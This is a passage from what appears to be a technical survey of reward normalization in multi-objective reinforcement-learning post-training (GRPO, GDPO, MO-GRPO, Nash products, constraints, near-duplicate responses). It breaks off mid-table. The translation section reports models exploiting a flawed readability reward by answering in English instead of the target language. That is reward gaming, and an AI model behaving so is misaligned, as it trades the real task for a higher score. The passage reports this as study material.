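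GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect even with one pass-or-fail reward. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that multiplying the training signal by a constant is equivalent to changing β. But GRPO's multiplier depends on the current success rate on the prompt, so no single value of β reproduces it.

Quantiles and log-sigmoids break the equivalence because they are nonlinear, so a gap in transformed scores is no longer a fixed multiple of the raw gap. The optimum keeps its form, with the transformed reward in the exponent, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows for a transformation that differs by prompt. The log-sigmoid acts like a weight that shrinks as a response improves. In the six-response example, response c wins under quantiles, which is impossible with any weights on the raw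 scores.

### Equal weights as a principle

A developer who is balancing helpfulness against brevity, and is responsible for the outcome, can reasonably choose weights by their results. This is harder to defend when each reward model represents a person, because a developer who tries several weightings and keeps the policy that looks best is deciding whose preferences prevail. Aziz compares normalizing utilities to giving each voter one vote and an equal say. People can agree to that rule before anyone knows which policy it favors.

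A promise of equal weights means nothing without a common unit for the rewards, though, and the weights-only view does not supply one. The principle of giving people an equal say does not supply one either, because rescaling the rewards to equal spread and rescaling them to equal range both satisfy it.

### Learning the weights from choices

Weights can also come from people's choices between outcomes. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, first infer a reward function from each expert's demonstrations of a task. They then train an agent on a weighted sum of these rewards, and at intervals they show one expert two of the agent's runs and ask which is better. They assume that

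P(first run preferred) = σ(w₁Δ₁ + … + wₙΔₙ),

where Δᵢ is the first run's total under reward i minus the second run's. At the start, all non-negative weights whose squares add up to at most 1 are equally likely. Each answer updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the agent trains on the average weights.

In a simulated emergency, an agent had to fight a fire and lead six people to safety. After 25 answers from a fixed rule that put rescues first, it saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 time steps on the fire. A second agent, with a single reward model trained on 1,000 such answers, saved 5.62 people and spent 12 time steps on the fire, but it lacked the first agent's demonstrations and ready-made reward for firefighting.

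In principle, learned weights correct for each reward's scale. If one reward's scores double, the weight inferred from the expert's answers halves. Peschl and colleagues normalize anyway, dividing each reward by the size of the average total that an agent imitating that expert receives under it.

They do this because large scores make the method overconfident. Suppose the first run is 10 points better on one reward and 10 points worse on another. Weights of 0.6 and 0.5 then give a 73% probability that the expert will choose the first run. If the expert chooses the other run, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of those weights by 0.27 (before rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1). If the scores were ten times as large, the multiplier would be 0.00005, so one careless answer could nearly rule out the right weights. The limit on the size of the weights also assumes that the rewards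 are on a certain scale, since a reward with tiny scores might need a weight above 1.

*MORAL* also lets a single expert decide the trade-off between everyone's rewards. The others have some protection because no weight can be negative. Peschl and colleagues tested this with a simulated expert who preferred runs that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both reward functions came from demonstrations that avoided them.

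Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, propose estimating an objective's weight from how often people mention it when stating their preferences. Rescaling a reward does not change these frequencies, so weights estimated this way cannot correct for its scale. Xiong and Singh assume that all rewards already lie between 0 and the same upper limit.

### The Nash product

The best-known rule without a common unit comes from John Nash's work on bargaining in 1950. Write Jᵢ for person i's expected reward under a policy and dᵢ for the disagreement point, which is what they would get if no agreement were reached. Among the policies that make everyone better off than that, the rule picks the one with the highest product of gains. For two people, changing the first person's unit and moving their zero have these effects:

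(cJ₁ − cd₁)(J₂ − d₂) = c · (J₁ − d₁)(J₂ − d₂)

(J₁ − d₁ + k)(J₂ − d₂) = (J₁ − d₁)(J₂ − d₂) + k(J₂ − d₂)

The first change leaves the best policy the same, and *S2T-RLHF* (2026) lists this invariance among the four properties that characterize Nash's solution. The second adds a term that depends on the policy and shifts the choice toward what the second person prefers.

Comparisons don't determine where the zero point of a reward is, so a developer has to choose it. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, a reworked version of the multi-party paper discussed earlier, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) add the same constant to everyone's rewards, large enough to make them all positive. They note that different constants can lead to different policies. A large constant also undoes the invariance, as the following example with two people and two policies shows.

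| Rewards | First policy | Second policy | Higher product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 × 9 = 18 | 5 × 4 = 20 | Second |
| Person 1's doubled | 4 × 9 = 36 | 10 × 4 = 40 | Second |
| Original, plus 10 for each person | 12 × 19 = 228 | 15 × 14 = 210 | First |
| Person 1's doubled, plus 10 for each person | 14 × 19 = 266 | 20 × 14 = 280 | Second |

Doubling person 1's rewards changes the winner only when the constant is added, because a large constant makes the product behave like a sum.

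When the reference policy's expected reward is set as the zero point, the product depends only on how much each person gains from training. But training has to keep every gain positive, which *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) calls cumbersome to enforce at every step. The paper instead replaces each gain g with log(1 + eᵍ), which is always positive and close to g when g is large. Whether a gain is large depends on the reward's unit, so the invariance to scale is only approximate.

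Another version applies Nash's rule to each training step and measures gains from the current policy. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), the algorithm computes a separate gradient for each objective, the direction of change that would improve it fastest. It then looks for weights that make each objective's weight times its expected gain from the combined step equal 1. Doubling a reward doubles its gradient and halves its weight, which leaves the step unchanged unless the weight hits a limit the algorithm sets for numerical stability.

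*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) avoids negative values by using probabilities as utilities. A language model represents each person's opinion, and a statement's utility to that person is the probability that the model would write it. The method finds the probability distribution over statements with the highest product of expected utilities. This distribution is fair in the sense that no group, given a share of the probability proportional to its size, could use that share to make one member better off without making another worse off.

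However, a model's log-probabilities behave like rewards, and turning them into probabilities replaces invariance to scale with invariance to shifts. Adding a constant to a person's log-probabilities multiplies all their utilities by the same factor, which doesn't affect the result of maximizing the product, but doubling the log-probabilities squares the utilities, which can change the result.

### Limits and priorities

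A constraint replaces a weight with a requirement, such as that at most 1% of responses may break a rule. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, train a policy to maximize

J − λ₁(V₁ − L₁) − … − λₖ(Vₖ − Lₖ),

where J is the expected main reward, the V are the rates at which the policy violates each rule, and the L are the permitted rates. Each multiplier λ rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. Training thus finds the weights, and the developer supplies the limits.

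If GRPO adds the reward and violation terms before normalizing, their units affect the result again, as they do with ordinary weights. In a simulated grid world, adding the terms first drove violations of two rules almost to zero, well below the permitted 1%, even though the learned multipliers were small. Girgis and colleagues therefore z-score the reward and each violation signal separately before applying the multipliers. They also tested this on math word problems, rewarding brevity and setting constraints on correctness and format. With separate z-scores, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of the problems correctly, compared with 73.1% without them, but its answers were about twice as long.

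Limits are easy to state for yes-or-no checks but not for reward models, since nobody knows what a harmlessness score of 2.3 guarantees. Using the same limit for every reward model also brings back the normalization problem. Xiong and Singh, for example, train toward a target set of acceptable rewards. In the strictest form of that set, every reward must reach the same number, so the rewards need a common unit and a common zero.

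A developer can also rank the objectives. In the conditional rewards that Liu and colleagues used for math problems, the less important reward is

r_minor if r_major ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

This rule requires an order of priority, a threshold t in the major reward's own unit, and a suitable zero for the minor reward. Suppose a correct but wordy answer earns 1 for accuracy and −3 for brevity. Its total is −2, while a wrong answer gets 0 and so scores higher. Rewards that are never negative avoid this. Once the major reward passes the threshold, the rule adds the two rewards as usual, and their relative weight matters again.

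### Learning only from clear improvements

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) trains on pass-or-fail checks and treats one response as better than another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. The method uses no weights, limits or zero points. Suppose one program passes tests 1 and 2, another passes only test 1, and a third passes only test 3. The first is better than the second, and the third can't be compared with either. Training raises the combined probability of all rankings that place the first program above the second, wherever the third falls.

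They tested this on FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, with 60 inputs as checks. In all 15 runs, the policy reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program, after about 100,000 samples on average. GRPO, rewarded for the share of checks passed, reached that level within 512,000 samples in only seven of 15 runs. In one version of the task, GRPO's programs passed 98% of the checks on average but almost never passed the check for 33, the only input divisible by both of the chosen numbers.

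FizzBuzz has solutions that pass every check, so conflicts between checks eventually disappear, but when people have opposed preferences, there may be no response that satisfies everyone. In the six-response example, this rule eliminates d, e and f but can't choose between a, b and c, each of which won under one of the normalization formulas.

### Penalizing uneven rewards

Adding rewards lets a high score on one objective make up for a failure on another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, a method from Apple, replace the average of M z-scores with a soft minimum:

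A = −(1/k) · log[(e^(−kZ₁) + … + e^(−kZ_M))/M].

When k is close to 0, this is the average of the z-scores, as in GDPO. As k grows, it approaches the lowest z-score. For small k, it is roughly the average minus k/2 times the variance of the z-scores across objectives. A response with z-scores of 2 and −2 has the same average as one with two zeros, but at k = 1 the first gets −1.3 and the second gets 0.

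This method still needs normalized inputs because, like the worst-off rule, it compares scores across rewards. Montero and colleagues therefore z-score each reward first.

The researchers trained models on medical questions with 5 to 17 criteria each. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, their largest model averaged 0.254 at its best over five runs, compared with 0.207 for GDPO. By the end of training, the averages were 0.217 and 0.042. The soft minimum also gives more influence to criteria that score low by mistake. When the researchers randomly corrupted the labels for one criterion, its influence rose to 1.19 times an equal share with the soft minimum and 2.10 times with a hard minimum.

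Their criteria came with priority weights, such as 1.0 for essential and 0.3 for optional, but z-scoring erased them. In exploratory single runs, applying the weights after z-scoring lowered the method's best score from 0.230 to at most 0.201, possibly because a small weight can increase a criterion's influence on a soft minimum. If a response has z-scores of 2 on both an essential and an optional criterion, the weights turn them into 2 and 0.6. The optional criterion is now lower, and at k = 1 a small improvement on it raises the result by more than the same improvement on the essential one.

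## Which responses the scale is computed from

Z-scores, min-max scaling and ranks all depend on a reference sample, so changing the sample can change which response wins, even when the responses added or removed could not have won.

### Losing responses that change the winner

In the six-response example, b won under min-max scaling, a won under z-scores, and c won when we counted how many responses each one beat. A small change to the sample changes the winner under each method. The last three columns show the new totals.

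| Method | Change to the sample | Old winner | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Remove f | b | **1.53** | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Z-scores | Add a second copy of f | a | 1.85 | **1.92** | 1.25 |
| Responses beaten | Add two responses, scored 17 and 16 by A, 0.5 and 0.25 by B | c | **11** | 9 | 10 |

Both reward models rank response f last. With f in the sample, both models' scores have a range of 20, so a point of A is worth one point of B. Without f, A's scores run from 11 to 20 and B's from 1 to 20, so a point of A is worth about 2.1 points of B. Response a beats b whenever a point of A is worth more than 1.125 points of B, so removing f puts a ahead of b.

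The second copy of f raises A's standard deviation from 5.96 to 6.87, but B's only from 6.99 to 7.28. The exchange rate under z-scores therefore falls from 1.17 to 1.06, which is just low enough for b to win.

In the last row, the two new responses fall between a and c under reward model A and below both under reward model B. Response a beats them under both models and gains four wins, while c beats them only under B and gains two. Adding only the first new response would leave a and c tied at nine wins, and adding the second, which is nearly a copy of the first, puts a ahead.

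### Near-duplicate responses

Samples from language models contain many rewordings of the same answers because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a model's probability tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer. The number of rewordings depends on how the developer generated and filtered the responses as well as on what people prefer.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, studied how near-duplicate responses affect reward models. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a response that is similar enough to an existing one has an arbitrarily small effect on the learned scores. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry training with a penalty on large scores is not robust, because it is linked to the Borda count, in which a response earns extra credit for beating each extra copy of another.

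Procaccia and colleagues also built an example to show that the problem can occur, though they don't estimate how often it does. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris that featured food, art or romance, and played three types of annotators who cared about these topics to different degrees. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, art scored highest.

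Min-max scaling passes the same test, as long as similar responses get similar scores, because a near-copy barely moves the lowest or highest score. Z-scores and ranks fail it because they depend on how many responses of each kind are in the sample. The weakness of min-max scaling is that it changes sharply when the only f is removed from the sample.

As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by how unusual it is. They treat responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response. For example, responses at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy is added near one of the 0.375 corners, that corner and the copy together get 0.42. Training with these weights is provably robust to near-copies, and in the Paris example the average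 scores stayed roughly the same.

A developer could use the same weights to compute a sample's mean, standard deviation or ranks. But someone would still have to define similarity, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to that definition.

Whether copies should count for less depends on what the sample is meant to represent. Quantile rewards estimate the chance that a response beats one the reference policy would write, so for that purpose a common answer should count more than a rare one. But if the sample is meant to represent the options people are choosing between, the number of paraphrases of each option is irrelevant.

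Methods without a common scale can have a similar problem. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in majority votes. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies of a response do not affect the lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are.

### One prompt, one batch or a fixed dataset

A developer also has to decide how many prompts the sample covers. GRPO and similar methods use the responses to a single prompt. Other methods pool all the responses in a training batch, or compute the statistics once over a dataset and keep them fixed.

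Pooling raw scores brings back the arbitrary offset that Bradley–Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores. Suppose a reward's standard deviation is 1 among responses to the same prompt, and the prompts' average scores have a standard deviation of 3. The variances add, so the pooled standard deviation is

√(1² + 3²) = 3.16.

Only reward differences between responses to the same prompt affect the best policy. If a share ρ of a reward's variance lies between prompts, its standard deviation pooled across prompts is 1/√(1 − ρ) times its within-prompt standard deviation. At ρ = 0.9, dividing by the pooled value makes the divisor 3.16 times as large, which cuts the reward's influence to about a third. Two rewards with the same pooled standard deviation can therefore have very different influence if their values of ρ differ.

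The offsets can be informative. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used each of six reward models to pick the best 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts. The responses picked on raw scores had average human helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, lowered the average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models. The largest drop was for one of the three models trained on pairwise comparisons, so a model can learn a useful offset even when its training does not constrain the offset.

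This matters for choosing training data, where responses to different prompts compete. It is a weaker argument for pooling rewards, because a developer who knows that one prompt has better answers than another still doesn't know how much a gap between two answers to the same prompt is worth. The harm from pooling also depends on ρ, which was 0.26 in the human ratings that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used. That value would make the divisor only 16% too large.

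Subtracting a pooled mean doesn't change the best policy, but it makes training noisier. If all eight responses to an easy prompt score above the batch average, the update raises the probability of all eight, including the worst, and the effect averages out only over many updates. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes an extreme case in which, with batch-wide statistics, the difficulty of each search query dominated the advantages and training achieved almost nothing. Normalizing within each query amplified noise, and subtracting the query's average without dividing by its standard deviation worked best.

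One compromise is to subtract each prompt's own mean and then divide by the spread of the whole batch. A variant of the training method REINFORCE++ does this, according to Wang and colleagues' survey of such methods. Subtracting the means removes the offsets before pooling, so the divisor in the example above is 1. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on math problems with two sizes of the Qwen3 model and found it clearly better than dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation.

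*Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral AI's reasoning model, compared normalizing within each prompt, within each small batch and not at all. Test performance was about the same for all three.

Both of those experiments concern how strongly each prompt affects training. When a developer z-scores several rewards separately, the choice of responses also determines how the rewards trade off on each prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contrasts a group of responses scored 0, 0.5 and 1 with one scored 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Suppose these are harmlessness scores for three replies to each of two prompts, one from a parent who says a child has swallowed a battery and one from someone who wants a name for a goldfish.

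| Prompt | Harmlessness scores | Z-scores within the prompt | Prompt's mean, pooled spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0, 0.5, 1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.72, 0, 1.72 |
| Goldfish | 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −0.17, 0, 0.17 |

Suppose a helpfulness model ranks the replies in the opposite order, with normalized scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22 on both prompts. With z-scores within each prompt and equal weights, the two rewards cancel exactly for every reply. With the pooled spread, the top reply depends on harmlessness for the battery prompt and on helpfulness for the goldfish prompt.

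But the pooled spread depends on the mix of prompts. If only one prompt in a hundred were like the battery question, the pooled standard deviation would fall from 0.29 to 0.06, and the battery replies would score −8.7, 0 and 8.7. Adding many harmless prompts to the training data therefore increases the weight of harmlessness on the dangerous ones.

Normalizing within each prompt is better if the same difference in a reward model's scores represents a larger difference in quality on some prompts than on others. For example, a reward model that saw few comparisons about pets in training might learn to give all answers about them nearly the same score. A narrow spread could mean that the answers are similar in quality or that the reward model is understating their differences, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

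Ichihara and colleagues made the most direct comparison for several rewards. They tested their method MO-GRPO, which z-scores each reward within each group, against a version that uses means and variances estimated once from 2021 translation data. Neither model learned to exploit the readability score by neglecting accuracy, and MO-GRPO did slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group.

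They still see drawbacks in fixed statistics, which require an extra pass over the data and may not suit every kind of text. For Chinese translations by a Llama model, the readability score had a standard deviation of 1.05 on social media posts and 1.53 on speech. If the scores for both were divided by 1.05, readability would have about 46% more weight on speech than on social media posts.

GDPO's batch step rescales the summed z-scores. Liu and colleagues saw training failures without this step, which suggests that the overall size of the updates matters. These failures are not evidence about whether per-prompt or pooled statistics set a better exchange rate between rewards, because GDPO z-scores each reward within each prompt with or without the batch step.

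### Small and nearly constant groups

A sample from one prompt is usually small, so its statistics are unreliable. With eight scores drawn from a normal distribution, the sample's standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter of the true value. The amount of one reward needed to offset a point of another therefore varies from sample to sample, even for the same prompt.

In the extreme case of two responses, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the sign of the gap between their rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that in larger groups, the distortion from this division varies irregularly with group size. The paper studies a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, where training settles on a mix of two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation shifted that mix by up to 0.19.

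These errors may matter less in practice because they partly average out over many groups. Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on translation into Japanese with two, four and six responses per group. Accuracy was 0.68, 0.69 and 0.69, respectively, and readability stayed between 0.75 and 0.76.

Groups that are nearly constant are a bigger problem. Suppose 15 of 16 responses satisfy a yes-or-no reward, such as correct formatting. The mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the z-scores are

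- failure: (0 − 0.94)/0.24 = −3.87
- each success: (1 − 0.94)/0.24 = 0.26

In a group of 16 responses, no z-score can be beyond 3.87 in either direction. If only one response fails the formatting check, its formatting z-score is −3.87. With equal weights, it can offset this penalty only by being the single outlier on another reward, with the other 15 responses tied below it. If all 16 pass, formatting has no influence.

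The penalty is the same if the failure is the checker's mistake. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in a training update when GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance, so reducing the standard deviation to a tenth raises the bound a hundredfold, other things being equal.

Some developers rely on the small constant added to the denominator to prevent this. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, train a model with GDPO and write that this constant stabilizes a reward that barely varies within a group. But the constant is typically 0.0001, as in the published MO-GRPO code, and adding that to 0.24 leaves the failure's score at −3.87.

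DAPO, another variant of GRPO, instead drops the groups in which every response passes or every response fails, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). A group stays in even if all but one of its responses pass. With several rewards, the responses in a group can all get the same formatting score but differ on accuracy, so dropping the whole group would discard a useful signal.

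Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by a pooled or fixed spread gives less extreme scores. If the divisor is 0.5, the standard deviation when half of all responses pass, the lone failure scores −1.88 and each success scores 0.13.

### Statistics that drift during training

Even for a single prompt, the spread of a reward model's scores depends on the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines reward variance for a particular policy and prompt, as a measure of how far apart the reward model scores the responses that the policy is likely to write. The spread usually shrinks when training makes bad responses rare. It may shrink more for some rewards than for others, so the exchange rates between rewards can change too.

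The six-response example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the policy often writes f at first and gradually stops. The table gives the value of one point of A in points of B, and a beats b when that value exceeds 1.125.

| Copies of f in the sample | Z-scores | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| One | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| None | 1.92 | 2.11 |

Recomputing the statistics at every step would train this policy first toward b and then toward a, even though the reward models and objective weights would not change.

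Pass-or-fail rewards drift in a similar way. Once a policy follows a formatting rule 99% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no failures, so formatting has no influence on them. Nearly all the other groups contain exactly one failure, which gets the maximum penalty of −3.87. Recomputed statistics therefore keep the formatting reward influential even when the policy almost always follows the rule. With a fixed divisor, the penalty per failure stays the same, so the reward's influence fades as failures become rare.

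Continuing to penalize violations strongly after they become rare may sometimes be useful. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model to solve math problems within a length limit, almost every answer met the limit after about 100 of the 500 training steps. The longest answer in each batch kept getting shorter with GDPO, but grew sharply after about 400 steps with ordinary GRPO, which z-scores only the total reward. GDPO's stronger penalty for rare violations could explain this, though the two methods differ in other ways.

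Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can also destabilize training. In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that models trained on easy problems soon gave very consistent answers, so the standard deviation became very small and dividing by it inflated the updates. Training was more stable and effective without the division. On hard problems, where the standard deviation stayed fairly high, leaving out the division made little difference.

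*SeeUPO* (2026) proves that dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number does not change which policy is best for that update, but this guarantee doesn't hold if the divisor varies by prompt. The proof doesn't settle whether batch-wide divisors are better when there are several rewards. If each reward has its own batch-wide divisor, the divisors act as objective weights for that step, and those weights change as the policy changes.

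Some methods slow the drift by including earlier responses in the calculation. *DCPO* (2025) averages a prompt's statistics over all the times it has come up in training, so the tenth time, the new responses make up a tenth of the total. Other methods keep running averages that gradually give old scores less weight. *K-Score* (2026) argues that the results depend on how fast that weight falls, and that these averages don't account for uncertainty in the estimates when the policy is changing. It proposes a Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements, which adjusts to that uncertainty.

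A developer can also stop the drift entirely by computing the statistics once from the starting model's responses. The exchange rates then stay fixed during training, but they depend partly on responses like f, which the trained policy no longer generates.

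## How much the choice changes a model trained on several objectives

Normalization makes the most difference when one reward's scores vary much more than another's and the model can exploit a flaw in the more variable reward. In other experiments the effect is usually a few percentage points, and a second team running the same comparison has not always found it. Nearly all the evidence comes from comparing two methods, z-scoring each reward separately and adding the raw rewards before z-scoring the total, as ordinary GRPO does.

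### Translation with an exploitable reward

Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO, their method that z-scores each reward separately, on English-to-Japanese translation. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters each on an accuracy reward and a readability reward, weighted equally. They then used GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, to compare each model's translations with those it produced before training.

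Each cell below gives the accuracy score, the readability score and, for trained models, the share of comparisons won.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.90, 35.6% | 0.66, 0.69, 68.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.74, 53.0% | 0.67, 0.67, 88.8% |
| Sarashina | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.62, 0.86, 66.0% | 0.69, 0.76, 76.8% |

GRPO raised readability but lowered accuracy in all three models. Llama learned to answer in English, and the judge preferred its translations from before training. MO-GRPO avoided this, and training on both rewards reduced accuracy only slightly. Sarashina reached 0.69 with MO-GRPO, compared with 0.70 when Ichihara and colleagues trained it with GRPO on accuracy alone.

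The Qwen results are harder to explain. MO-GRPO barely changed either of Qwen's scores, yet the judge preferred the new translations 88.8% of the time. Dr. GRPO, which adds raw rewards without dividing by the standard deviation, produced nearly the same two scores (0.67 and 0.66) but won only 69.6% of the time. The judge must have been responding to something that the average rewards don't capture, so a better balance between the rewards can't fully explain these win rates.

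The same team also trained models to translate into Chinese, using a different readability measure. Llama again learned to score well by not writing in the target language. The team then fixed the reward by adding a large penalty for any output that a language detector did not classify as Chinese.

| Method | Not Chinese | Win rate | Not Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
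| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. The penalty added 38 points to GRPO's win rate but only 2 to MO-GRPO's. The remaining gap between them was 2.5 points on about a thousand texts, which could easily be chance. So normalization made little difference once the penalty had fixed the reward. The argument for z-scores is that they limited the damage without anyone having to know about the flaw, whereas a developer can write such a penalty only after noticing it.

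Not every model exploits a flaw like this one. When Ichihara and colleagues repeated the Japanese experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 and left accuracy at 0.68. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO lowered accuracy from 0.59 to 0.57, while MO-GRPO raised it to 0.62.

They also ran a simulation in which an agent chooses repeatedly among 50 options, each with a hidden value. Each of three rewards equals that value plus a random error, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also has a tenth of the first subtracted from it. MO-GRPO found good options faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO. But all three rewards favor the same option on average, so the simulation tests how the methods handle noise, not conflicting objectives. Z-scores help here because the reward with the widest spread is also the least informative.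 If it were the most informative, dividing by its standard deviation would weaken the best signal.

### Two rewards that pull in opposite directions

In their third task, Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama to follow general instructions. A reward model scored each answer's quality and tended to favor long answers. A second reward was highest for answers within 10% of the length of a reference answer.

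| Model | Reward | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Quality | 5.55 | 5.81 | 6.24 | 5.51 |
| Qwen | Length | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Llama | Quality | 5.26 | 5.56 | 5.90 | 5.28 |
| Llama | Length | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

Models trained with GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved on quality but scored worse on length, while those trained with MO-GRPO barely changed on either. Ichihara and colleagues consider the small change a success because, in their view, it is best to stay close to the starting model when two important rewards conflict.

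That is a generous reading. If two rewards are exact opposites, their z-scores cancel for every response, and training with equal weights leaves the model unchanged. That is the right outcome only if the starting model was already on the Pareto front, meaning that no other model could do better on one reward without doing worse on the other. These rewards are probably not exact opposites, since an answer can improve without getting longer. Training with several different weights would show whether quality could rise at the same length, but this experiment used only equal weights and had no independent judge. The results show that z-scores kept training from favoring one reward at the expense of the other, but not that they made the model better.

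For any one prompt, Dr. GRPO balances the two rewards exactly as GRPO does, yet it moved both models considerably further. Some of the difference between methods in such tables therefore comes from the size of the updates rather than the balance between the rewards.

### Tool calling, math and code

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO, which z-scores each reward separately, adds them, and then rescales the sums over the batch, on three kinds of task. In the first, a model learned to call software tools such as a weather service. One reward was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 otherwise, and the other ran from −3 to 3 depending on how well the call matched the correct one. They trained each model five times and averaged the results on a standard tool-calling benchmark.

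| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO was more accurate by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger. The difference between GRPO with and without the division was much larger, even though both balance the rewards identically within each prompt. The division changes how much each prompt counts. Without it, a group of responses that differ only in format gets advantages up to six times smaller than a group that differs only in correctness, because the correctness reward has six times the range. With it, both groups get full-size advantages. The smaller advantages may be why the model trained without the division never learned the format,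 although Liu and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to unstable training.

The second task was competition math with a limit of 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response. One reward was 1 for a correct answer and the other was 1 for a response within the limit, so the two already had the same range. Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models and tested them on five sets of problems. GDPO's models exceeded the limit less often than GRPO's in all 15 comparisons, and their accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. The largest improvement in accuracy over GRPO was on AIME, a difficult competition, where the smallest model solved 29.4% of the problems after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It had solved 29.8% before training, so on that test GDPO mostly avoided the loss of accuracy that came with shorter answers under GRPO.

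Changing the objective weights had surprisingly little effect in this task. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of AIME responses over the limit changed by at most 0.4 points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. It clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. Since halving the weight on such an easily met limit did so little, the modest reweighting that comes from normalization is also unlikely to do much by shifting the average balance of the rewards. GDPO's tighter control of length more plausibly comes from its stronger penalty for rare violations.

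The effect was larger when Liu and colleagues changed the reward itself, giving the length reward only to correct responses. The table shows averages over the five test sets for the 7-billion-parameter model, calculated from the published results.

| Length reward | Method | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| For any short response | GRPO | 68.3% | 0.9% |
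| For any short response | GDPO | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct responses only | GRPO | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| For short, correct responses only | GDPO | 70.3% | 4.9% |

Used alone, GDPO added 0.6 points of accuracy and the conditional reward added none, but together they added 2.0 points. Much of that gain came from AIME, where accuracy rose from 50.2% with neither change to 57.7% with both, slightly above the model's 55.4% before training.

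On the third task, programming, the benefit of GDPO depended on the set of rewards. With rewards for passing tests and for short, correct responses, GDPO raised the average pass rate over four test sets from 60.9% to 63.4% and left length violations about the same. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were equal at about 62%, but GDPO reduced length violations from 15.5% to 12.1% and the share of programs with errors from 14.2% to 12.8%.

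### GRPO and GDPO as other teams' baselines

The results above all come from researchers testing methods they proposed. Two other teams compared GRPO with GDPO while testing their own methods, so they had less reason to favor either one.

In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call tools, with two, three and four rewards. They measured the weighted reward during training, then accuracy on 500 new prompts, scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit.

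| Rewards | Training reward, GRPO | Training reward, GDPO | New prompts, GRPO | New prompts, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
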